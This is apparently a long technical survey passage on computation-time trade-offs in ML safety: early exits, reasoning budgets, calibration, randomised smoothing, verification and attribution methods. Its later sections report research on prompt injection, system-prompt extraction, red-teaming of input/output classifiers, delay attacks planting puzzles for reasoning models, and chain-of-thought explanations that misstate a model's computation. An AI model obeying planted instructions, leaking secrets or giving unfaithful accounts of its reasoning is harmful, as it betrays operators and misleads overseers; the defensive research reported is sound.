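Investigators found that the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. After the crash, Uber made several changes that didn't require a faster computer or a more accurate classifier. It changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its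 limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving.

### Early exits

Even with a single reading, a system has to choose when to stop computing. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it for as long as time allows. A route planner, for example, might start with any drivable route and keep looking for shorter ones until the car reaches the next junction. Events outside the program determine when an anytime algorithm stops, whereas an early-exit network stops once its own confidence in an answer is high enough.

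BranchyNet (2016) added small classifiers to the intermediate layers of a network. An input leaves at the first classifier whose output has low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on one label. Say the obstacle detector's network takes 20 milliseconds and has extra exits after 5, 10 and 15 milliseconds. If 60%, 20% and 10% of readings leave at these exits, the average time falls to 8.5 milliseconds, ignoring the time the exit classifiers take. The hardest readings still take 20 milliseconds, so early exits don't help engineers who must meet a deadline on every reading. An attacker can also design inputs that never leave early, as the next section describes.

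*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) gives an entropy threshold below which an answer must be right, for inputs whose loss stays below a known bound. Such a bound means that the correct label has at least a certain probability, say 20%. A wrong label can then have at most 80%, so any answer with more than 80% confidence must be right. The same is true of any answer with an entropy below 0.50, the entropy of an 80–20 split. But nobody can check the loss on a new input without knowing its label, and attacks work by raising that loss.

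A statistical guarantee needs no such bound. CALM, a 2022 method for language models, sets its exit threshold with a guarantee of this kind. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, extended the approach to other tasks and needed far fewer held-out examples. For a classifier, their simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Run *n* labelled held-out cases through the whole network and record the answer at every exit.
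2. For each possible confidence threshold, count the cases in which stopping early replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and subtract those in which it does the opposite.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (count + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than the tolerated loss of accuracy.

With 99 held-out cases and a tolerance of 5%, the count can be at most 4. The extra 1 allows for the next case being a bad one, much as in conformal prediction. The guarantee assumes that accuracy rises on average from one exit to the next, but not that it rises for every input. The final layer is sometimes wrong on an input that an earlier exit got right, which researchers call overthinking.

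On ImageNet, with 100 held-out images and a tolerance of 5%, this procedure let four early-exit networks skip about 61% of their layers on average. Its guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. A stricter version, which keeps the loss within the tolerance for at least 90% of held-out sets, let them skip about 46%.

Preserving good confidence estimates took more computing than preserving good answers. On street scenes where a network labels every pixel, Jazbec and colleagues saved 34% to 36% of the layers when they limited the loss in labelling quality to 0.05. When they limited the loss in the Brier score to 0.05, they saved 14% to 19%, and with a limit of 0.01 they saved nothing. The two scores have different scales, so equal limits aren't equally strict. But a network may keep improving its probabilities after its answer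 stops changing, and a vehicle that brakes at a probability of 2% depends on them.

This guarantee, like the conformal one, covers only the average over all inputs. If 60% of readings leave at the first exit and the whole 5-point loss occurs there, accuracy on those readings falls by 8.3 points. *SAFE-KD* (2026) therefore calibrates each exit separately and limits the error rate among the answers that exit accepts.

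All these guarantees require the held-out cases to resemble those in use. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) keeps this assumption even though it deals with prompts with corrupted material. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) tries to relax it by adjusting the threshold during use. True labels are usually missing then, so it trains a small network beforehand to estimate how reliable each exit's confidence is, but that estimate can be wrong when conditions change.

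### How long a language model should reason

A reasoning model spends most of its time on its chain of thought. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) interrupted models at intervals to see what they would answer. In one problem, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find Allen's age in ten years, which is 109. With no reasoning, and again after 128 tokens, Qwen3-32B answered 99, Allen's present age. It answered 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 tokens on. It kept reasoning until token 1,060, so it could have stopped about halfway through. But a rule that stopped as soon as two successive answers agreed would have returned 99.

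The researchers compared a small classifier, trained to predict from the provisional answers whether stopping early would lose a correct answer, with a fixed cut-off that stopped every question after the same number of tokens. They set both with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of questions would change from right to wrong. Over 15 combinations of model and task, the classifier saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed cut-off saved 20.5%. The classifier saved 17 percentage points more than the cut-off on arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B, but 14.3 points less on a set of multiple-choice questions. A fixed cut-off also limits how long the slowest responses take, which matters when there is a deadline. In a test with a smaller model, response times fell in proportion to the number of tokens.

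As with image classifiers, the guarantee did not hold when conditions changed. When Dong and colleagues set a rule on one task and used it on another, losses exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Recalibrating on the new task brought losses back within the limit every time.

Some questions are too hard for a model however long it reasons, and a model that stops only when it is highly confident will spend the most time on these. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) therefore adds a second threshold, at which the model gives up because it is unlikely to solve the problem within its budget. The user chooses the acceptable error rates. The two thresholds resemble the two boundaries of Wald's test, except that at the second one the model abstains instead of giving the opposite answer.

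Unless the model looks something up, more reasoning only reworks what was already in the question, whereas more readings give the obstacle detector new evidence about the road. Longer reasoning often helps, because a model may need many steps to extract an answer, but it can also lead the model to give weight to irrelevant details. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, the model had to count the user's fruits from a prompt that listed an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant probabilities or computer code.

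Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the prompt included irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80% when it included irrelevant code. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy with irrelevant code improved with a larger reasoning budget. In a separate grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to replace sensible assumptions with plausible but wrong ones. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

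In one experiment, Gema and colleagues asked models for more or less reasoning, so differences in accuracy were due to the request. In another, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only in the second experiment. The model may have reasoned for longer because it had already gone wrong, so a limit on length might not have helped. The tasks were designed to expose the problem, and the researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Newer models have since replaced those they tested.

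Longer reasoning can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines the overconfidence gap at each reasoning budget as average confidence minus accuracy. If a larger budget raises accuracy from 70% to 75% but average confidence from 72% to 90%, the gap grows from 2 to 15 points. Anyone who relies on the model's confidence to decide when to check an answer is then worse off.

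Whether reasoning improves calibration depends on how engineers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, reasoning usually made confidence based on token probabilities less well calibrated. For InternVL3-9B on mathematical questions, expected calibration error rose from 4.7% to 20.0%. A likely reason is that by the end of a chain of thought, the answer is already in the text, so the model gives it a high probability whether or not it is right.

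With reasoning, confidence based on agreement between several sampled answers became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. Each sample is a fresh chain of thought, so a mistake in one may not appear in the others. Agreement was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 cases with reasoning, while token probabilities were the best in 13 of 16 without it. But measuring agreement requires several complete chains of thought. If a service runs them one after another, ten samples take about ten times as long as one. If it runs them in parallel, the user waits for the slowest, and the service still uses about ten times as much computation.

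### The time it takes to estimate confidence

Image classifiers that use ensembles or dropout also need extra computation, because they make several passes through a network. Other methods train one network to produce both an answer and a measure of how much evidence supports it. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, DAPPr, and compares its speed with that of other methods on photographs of dogs.

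DAPPr's network outputs a positive number for each label. Each label's share of the total serves as its probability, and the total indicates how much the network has learned about inputs of this kind. Outputs of 90 for "obstacle" and 10 for "clear" give a 90% probability of an obstacle, and so do outputs of 18 and 2. The measure of ignorance is the number of labels divided by the total, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The detector can therefore distinguish a familiar but blurred reading from an unfamiliar one. The method uses possibility theory, in which the plausibility scores of the hypotheses don't have to add up to one.

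The first two columns below are the published timings. The last applies their ratios to the obstacle detector, whose network takes 20 milliseconds.

| Method | Inference time | Obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, DAPPr and seven other methods | 52 s | 20 ms |
| RS-NN | 56 s | 22 ms |
| F-EDL | 61 s | 23 ms |
| PostNet | 96 s | 37 ms |
| DAEDL | 264 s | 102 ms |

DAEDL would miss the detector's 100-millisecond deadline. The timings don't include dropout or ensembles, but the experiments used ten passes for dropout and ten networks for ensembles, so either would take about 200 milliseconds if run sequentially. The published times are in seconds, without the number of images they cover, so only their ratios are useful, and these could differ on other hardware.

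The slower methods were not always better. Ni and colleagues scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 100 as the best score. On the dog photographs, DAPPr scored 87.9, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks 87.8, a single ordinary network 84.6 and dropout 80.0. An ensemble of ten DAPPr networks scored 90.8. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble of ordinary networks scored 94.9 against DAPPr's 94.4, and it classified 75.5% of images correctly against 70.9%. The confidence score tends to rise with accuracy, so small differences may not reflect better confidence.

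Two single-network methods, DAPPr and IB-EDL, gave better calibration than an ensemble when Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on multiple-choice science questions. Expected calibration error was 11.3% with ordinary training, 8.9% with an ensemble, 3.1% with DAPPr and 2.3% with IB-EDL. On these tests, much of the time that ensembles take to estimate confidence was unnecessary for good calibration. For the obstacle detector, a single-network method would leave 80 of the 100 milliseconds free for other work.

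## The computing time that robustness costs, and attacks that cause delay

The obstacle detector could use its 80 spare milliseconds to resist attacks. Adversarial training doesn't need them, because its extra computing happens during training and the finished network runs at its usual speed. But it doesn't prove that a particular decision would survive an attack. Randomised smoothing provides that proof by running the network on each input as many as 100,000 times.

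### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing came up earlier as a way to limit how far an attack can move the score behind a prediction set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to a classifier's decision. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation *σ*.
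2. Run 100 copies through the network and note the most common label.
3. Run *n* fresh copies and count how many get that label. The copies must be fresh because the label may have won the first vote partly by luck.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound *p* on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy this label. The bound is allowed to be wrong with a small probability *α*.
5. If *p* is above one half, return the label with a certified radius *R*. Otherwise abstain.

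The certified radius is the size of change to the image below which the majority label stays the same:

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

As with prediction sets, an attack of length *δ* can lower Φ⁻¹(*p*) by at most *δ*/*σ*. The label keeps its majority as long as the result is above zero, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so an attack must have a length of at least *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*) to overturn the decision. On an ImageNet photograph, an attack of length 1 can change one pixel by 255 or each of 1,000 pixels by 8.

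Suppose all *n* copies get the same label. If the true probability of that label were *p*, all the copies would agree with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to *α* gives the lower bound:

*p* = *α*^(1/*n*)

With 100 copies and *α* = 0.001, *p* is 0.933, which corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations, so with noise of 0.5 the certified radius is 0.75. The table gives the radius for more copies, and for cases in which only 90% of the copies agree.

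| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 s |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 | 110 s |

Cohen and colleagues measured the first and last times, and the other two are estimated on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of copies. When all the copies agree, using a thousand times as many makes the radius only about two and a half times as large. When 90% agree, the radius cannot exceed 0.64, however many copies are used. Cohen and colleagues prove that no formula based on *p* alone can justify a larger radius.

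The vehicle travels 2.2 kilometres in 110 seconds. Certifying a small CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. A decision without a certified radius takes much less computing time, since 100 noisy copies of the image are usually enough to find the majority label. With noise of 0.25, this gave the right answer for 65% of ImageNet images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. The program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates by altering an image so that the votes split almost evenly. The certificate guarantees that the majority label stays the same, but not that 100 copies will be enough to identify it.

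Smoothing reduces accuracy as well as adding computing time, because more noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of ImageNet images right and could certify 49% at a radius of 0.5. With noise of 1, it got 44% right and could certify 12% at a radius of 3.

Later work has reduced the time, mostly by using fewer copies. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) fixes the desired radius in advance and starts with a small batch. It stops if the batch proves that radius or shows that a proof is unlikely, and otherwise uses a much larger batch. With noise of 0.5 and a desired radius of 0.5, *p* must reach 84%, and 40 unanimous copies are enough to show that it does. Repeated checks require a few more copies because they share the allowed failure probability. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification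 for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) chooses the number of copies for each image, which made certification on ImageNet more than four times as fast but reduced the radius by 0.10.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using a tenth or a hundredth of the copies commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. In the table, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces it by 36% when all copies agree and by 12% when 90% do. Even with a hundredth of the copies, certifying an image takes about a second, in which the vehicle travels 22 metres. That delay is acceptable when engineers certify a sample of typical readings before deployment, which is the use Seferis and colleagues have in mind. But the certificates apply to the majority vote, so the vehicle would still have to process many noisy copies of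 every reading while driving.

### Proofs before deployment

Formal verification can do all the extra computation before deployment. A program called a verifier proves that the network behaves as required for every input in some region, and the deployed network then runs once per input at its normal speed.

Most verifiers work through the network layer by layer and compute the range of values that each unit could take. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise, and another outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and zero otherwise. The final score is 1.5 minus both outputs, and the engineers want to prove that it is always positive. Each unit can reach 1, so a verifier that treats them separately can prove only that the score is at least −0.5. But the two units are never active together. If the verifier splits the region at zero, one unit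 is always zero in each half, so the score is at least 0.5. However, each split can double the number of cases to check, so 30 splits could produce about a billion.

Neural network verifiers compete each year on standard problems with a time limit. A verifier solves a problem by proving that a given property holds or by finding an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026.

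| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance problems once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The networks in the second row draw a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. Their results show that a large network can still be tractable to verify if it has few inputs. The CIFAR-100 result understates what verifiers can do, because the organisers had removed the images that a simple method could verify. The CIFAR-100 classifiers are also much smaller than the ResNet-50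 that Cohen and colleagues smoothed in 2019, which has about 25 million parameters.

Even networks trained to make proofs easier can take too long to verify. One participant trained six such networks and gave the leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% of those for one network. That network classified 85.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier proved that 60.3% of the images would still be classified correctly after changes of 2/255. The corresponding figures for a narrower network were 83.5% and 66.0%. The wider network may be just as robust, because its unfinished proofs could add up to 14 percentage points to its 60.3%.

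With present methods, training for provable robustness lowers accuracy much more than training for empirical robustness does. With the larger budget of 8/255, the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks classified 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. The adversarially trained network at the top of RobustBench reaches 93.7% on ordinary images and 73.7% under attack. The 73.7% is only an upper bound, but the gap on ordinary images doesn't depend on it.

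A proof about collision avoidance covers whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, so it still holds in flight. A proof about an image classifier usually covers only tiny changes to one test image, and the next camera image on the road will fall outside every region already proved. The vehicle would then need a new proof for every image, and the competition allowed 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 problem. For a camera, verification before deployment therefore shows how often decisions are robust on a test set, but it doesn't show that the next decision will be robust. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while processors round their results, so a proof can fail for inputs very close to the limit.

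### More reasoning as a defence

Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, but more time to reason can also make a reasoning model more robust. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering.

In the simplest tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker wrote this passage to try to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. Longer attacks worked better, but for any given length their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in web pages. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve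 ordinary answers, despite the exceptions described in the previous section, so the main drawback of this defence is delay rather than the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, but persistent attackers still succeeded.

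Zaremba and colleagues list several exceptions:

- More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could remove the harmful purpose from a question and ask for the same information in neutral terms, and the answer might then break no rule.
- A little reasoning was sometimes worse than almost none, because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions, such as multiplying by 7.
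- Attackers could persuade a model to reason less and then exploit the weakness. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor can detect it, since the reasoning is unusually short.
- At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on those with a typical amount. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which the researchers call "nerd sniping".

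The last exception is consistent with the main result. Raising the setting helped on average, but an unusually long response at a given setting was often a sign of trouble.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that the benefit varies because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most. Some training on attacked data should therefore make each extra second of reasoning more effective, so engineers may do better to combine the two defences than to choose between them.

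### Reasoning that attackers can read

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by making a model answer when it reached its token limit and adding the word "Wait" to keep it going when it was about to stop early.

For QwQ-32B, raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that the model ignored from about 35% to 75%. The share of attacks that failed to extract a secret from its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts told the models to ignore other instructions, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to models having more room to recognise and apply this rule. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% at every length. Using 160 times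 as many tokens is a lot of extra computation for a gain of 40 percentage points, at least for a service that has to answer quickly.

These figures are based only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues then looked for forbidden material anywhere in the chain of thought, which an attacker could read if the service displayed it. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's score against planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

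Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each token has at least a probability *r* of revealing something forbidden, the probability that a chain of *L* tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance *r* of introducing forbidden material, the chance that a chain contains some is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but adding tokens to a chain can't remove forbidden material it already contains.

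Wu and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is leaked as soon as it appears in a visible chain of thought, but a planted instruction does no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it. Hiding the chain helps, but it also stops users from checking it, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal it. Some models use tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can trigger a harmful action before the model gives its final answer.

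### Screening a language model's traffic

Separate classifiers can screen a language model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system, developed by Anthropic. Its developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used language models to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One screens the user's input, and the other screens the model's output as it appears and can stop it partway through.

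Anthropic reported that the system increased the computing needed for a response by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 3,800 extra refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. It evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it, which closes a gap in the older system, whose output classifier processed only the response. Running a large classifier on whole conversations takes a lot of computation, so one that needs less screens everything first and passes on only suspicious cases. This resembles the chain of models that the Berkeley agenda proposed. The new system also uses very small classifiers that read the language model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway.

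Together, these changes cut computation to a fortieth of what a single large classifier for whole conversations uses. The comparison is not with the 2025 system, so the saving can't simply be applied to its 23.7%. An invented example shows how a factor of 40 could arise. If every conversation goes through a small classifier that uses 1 unit of computation, and 1.5% also go through a large one that uses 100, the average is 2.5 units instead of 100.

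In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, no one found a method that got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Some attacks may still have worked on some of the questions, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the new system used less computation and had a lower refusal rate without an obvious loss of protection, so much of the earlier system's added computation and refusals were due to its design.

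### Attacks that cause delay

The quick first stage creates a new weakness. In the invented example, an attacker who makes every conversation look suspicious raises the computation needed for each from an average of 2.5 units to 101. Early exits and randomised smoothing with a variable number of copies have the same weakness, because they save time by doing less work on easy inputs. An attacker can cancel the saving by making every input hard, without causing any wrong answers.

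Shumailov and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020. They searched for inputs, which they called sponge examples, that made a network use as much energy or time as possible, and increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. Language models are easier targets than ordinary image classifiers, because the amount of computation they do depends on how many tokens they read and write, while an image classifier does almost the same arithmetic for every picture.

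Early exits remove this protection from image classifiers. Hong and colleagues (2021) altered images slightly so that none of the intermediate classifiers reached the confidence needed to stop. The attack removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits and made responses 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical deployment on small connected devices. Adversarial training gave only limited protection, which is unsurprising because it normally trains a network to keep its answer correct without also training it to reach that answer early.

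In the earlier example of an obstacle detector with early exits, the attack would raise the average time from 8.5 milliseconds to 20. A single camera would still meet its 100-millisecond deadline. But if engineers had relied on the 8.5-millisecond average and connected ten cameras to one processor, half the readings would miss the deadline under attack, because all ten would take 200 milliseconds instead of the normal 85.

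Reasoning models have a much wider range of running times, so an attacker has more to gain. Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *OverThink* by planting unrelated puzzles in text that a model reads to answer a question. The models still gave suitable answers, but used up to 18 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions and up to 46 times as many on another. At 46 times the length, a response that normally takes 5 seconds would take almost four minutes. The operator would pay for the extra computing, and an accuracy check would not detect the attack because the answer would still be correct.

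The most dependable defence is a fixed limit on time or tokens, with enough hardware for every input to reach it. Shumailov and colleagues likewise recommend planning for the worst case instead of the average. This gives up some of the savings from adaptive methods, but perhaps only a little, since Dong and colleagues found that a fixed cut-off saved almost as many reasoning tokens on average as a trained stopping rule. Zaremba and colleagues suggest watching for unusually short responses, and operators can also watch for unusually long ones, although some legitimate questions need long answers.

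When the obstacle detector reaches its limit, it can use the answer from its latest exit or tell the vehicle to slow down, so an attacker who can't delay it may still make it less accurate or more cautious. Zaremba and colleagues found that some successful attacks on reasoning models worked by distracting the model with irrelevant tasks. With a fixed token limit, the tokens used on those tasks leave fewer for checking whether the request breaks a rule.

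## Kinds of explanation and tests of whether they are true to the model

Engineers can check a system's accuracy against labels and measure its speed. Explanations are harder to check because usually nobody knows the correct one. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and when asked how, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Researchers who examined its internal activations found that it had also used something like a memorised table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to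 a number near 60. The description was plausible because people do add by carrying, but it left out part of what the model did.

### Three kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to read. A lender's model might add two points for a steady job, subtract three for a missed payment and approve anyone whose total is above zero. The explanation of such a model is the model itself, so it is necessarily faithful.

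When people can't follow a model's workings directly, software can compute an attribution after the decision. An attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the credit for that decision. For the obstacle detector, it might be a copy of the camera image with the pixels that contributed most to the output "obstacle" shown brightest. This attribution reduces millions of arithmetic steps to one number per pixel, so it always leaves out part of the computation.

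A language model can also explain its answer in writing, either in a chain of thought before the answer or in a justification afterwards. Written explanations are the easiest kind to understand, but a model produces them the way it produces any other text, and they need not match the computation behind the answer.

Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. A complete list of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could follow it, and every simplification loses detail. How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

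### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

Suppose the obstacle detector outputs 1 whenever a reading contains brake lights or a moving shape, and 0 otherwise. If a reading contains both, how much credit should each get for the output?

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. Without the brake lights, the moving shape still triggers the detector, so the output stays at 1 and the brake lights get no credit. Removing only the moving shape also leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out credits neither sign, although together they are the whole reason for the decision.

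Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method starts with no features, adds them one by one in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes when it is added:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! · (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *M* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that excludes feature *i*, |*S*| is the size of *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two signs, there are two orders. Whichever sign comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

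Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features. Each feature can be present or absent, so every extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million and 30 have more than a billion. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, but engineers have to estimate the values for an arbitrary network. KernelSHAP, a common method, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits the values by weighted regression. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses at most 512 combinations per explanation.

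LIME also runs the model on altered copies of the input, but it gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, and the coefficients of that sum are the attribution. If LIME uses all four combinations of the two signs and counts them equally, each sign gets 0.5. If the original counts for 1, the copies missing one sign for 0.3 each and the copy missing both for 0.1, each sign gets only about 0.25. The more LIME concentrates on close copies, the closer each sign's attribution gets to the zero that leave-one-out gives. The explanation therefore depends on how LIME weights the copies, a setting that has nothing to do with the detector.

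All three methods also need a definition of "absent". Delaunay compares deleting a word with replacing it with a placeholder. Deletion leaves a sentence that may still read naturally, while a placeholder keeps the other words in position but introduces a symbol that may never have appeared in training. For images, engineers have to choose between covering a region with a grey patch, blurring it and filling it with pixels from other pictures.

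Suppose a second detector outputs 1 only if brake lights and a moving shape are both present. Shapley values again give each sign ½, even though removing the brake lights would change this detector's decision and not the original's. An engineer therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether the vehicle would have braked without the brake lights. Leave-one-out gives the correct answer for both detectors, since removing the brake lights lowers the output by 0 for the original and by 1 for the second.

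### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Shapley values as usually computed have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

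Suppose a lender's model uses only income and predicts a 60% chance of approval for one applicant, compared with an average of 50% across applicants. Completeness fixes income's attribution at the difference, 10 percentage points, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's chance. Neural networks are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution, because the attribution also depends on the network's outputs for very different applicants.

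Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it in a model that lacks it, each taken for the least favourable model. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 50% on both, and always answering "yes" scores 100% and 0%, so guessing already reaches this limit.

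The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so real networks might behave better. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas an engineer would more often ask about a region such as a wheel.

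The result leaves several ways to answer such questions:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- For a sufficiently small change to one feature, the gradient gives a reliable answer.
- For larger changes, engineers can run the model on altered inputs and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would reveal with over 90% probability, and without false alarms, whether ten watermark pixels on an X-ray affect the output. This assumes that the output can't change too abruptly, and the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

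Shapley values are still meaningful despite the theorem, because they divide the difference from the baseline in a consistent way, but people often want to know something else. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that crediting groups of features can avoid it. In the either-sign example, the brake lights and moving shape would get a joint credit of 1, which correctly implies that removing both would change the decision.

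### Tests for attributions

The most common test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and runs the model again. If *p* is the probability of the original decision, the two usual scores are:

comprehensiveness = *p*(all features) − *p*(all except the top *k*)

sufficiency = *p*(all features) − *p*(only the top *k*)

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the features it ranks highest greatly lowers the predicted probability, and low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those features lowers it little. Suppose the detector gives an obstacle a probability of 95%. If removing the top tenth of the pixels lowers this to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If those pixels alone give 90%, sufficiency is 0.05. Delaunay averages both scores over several values of *k*, from 1% to 50% of the features.

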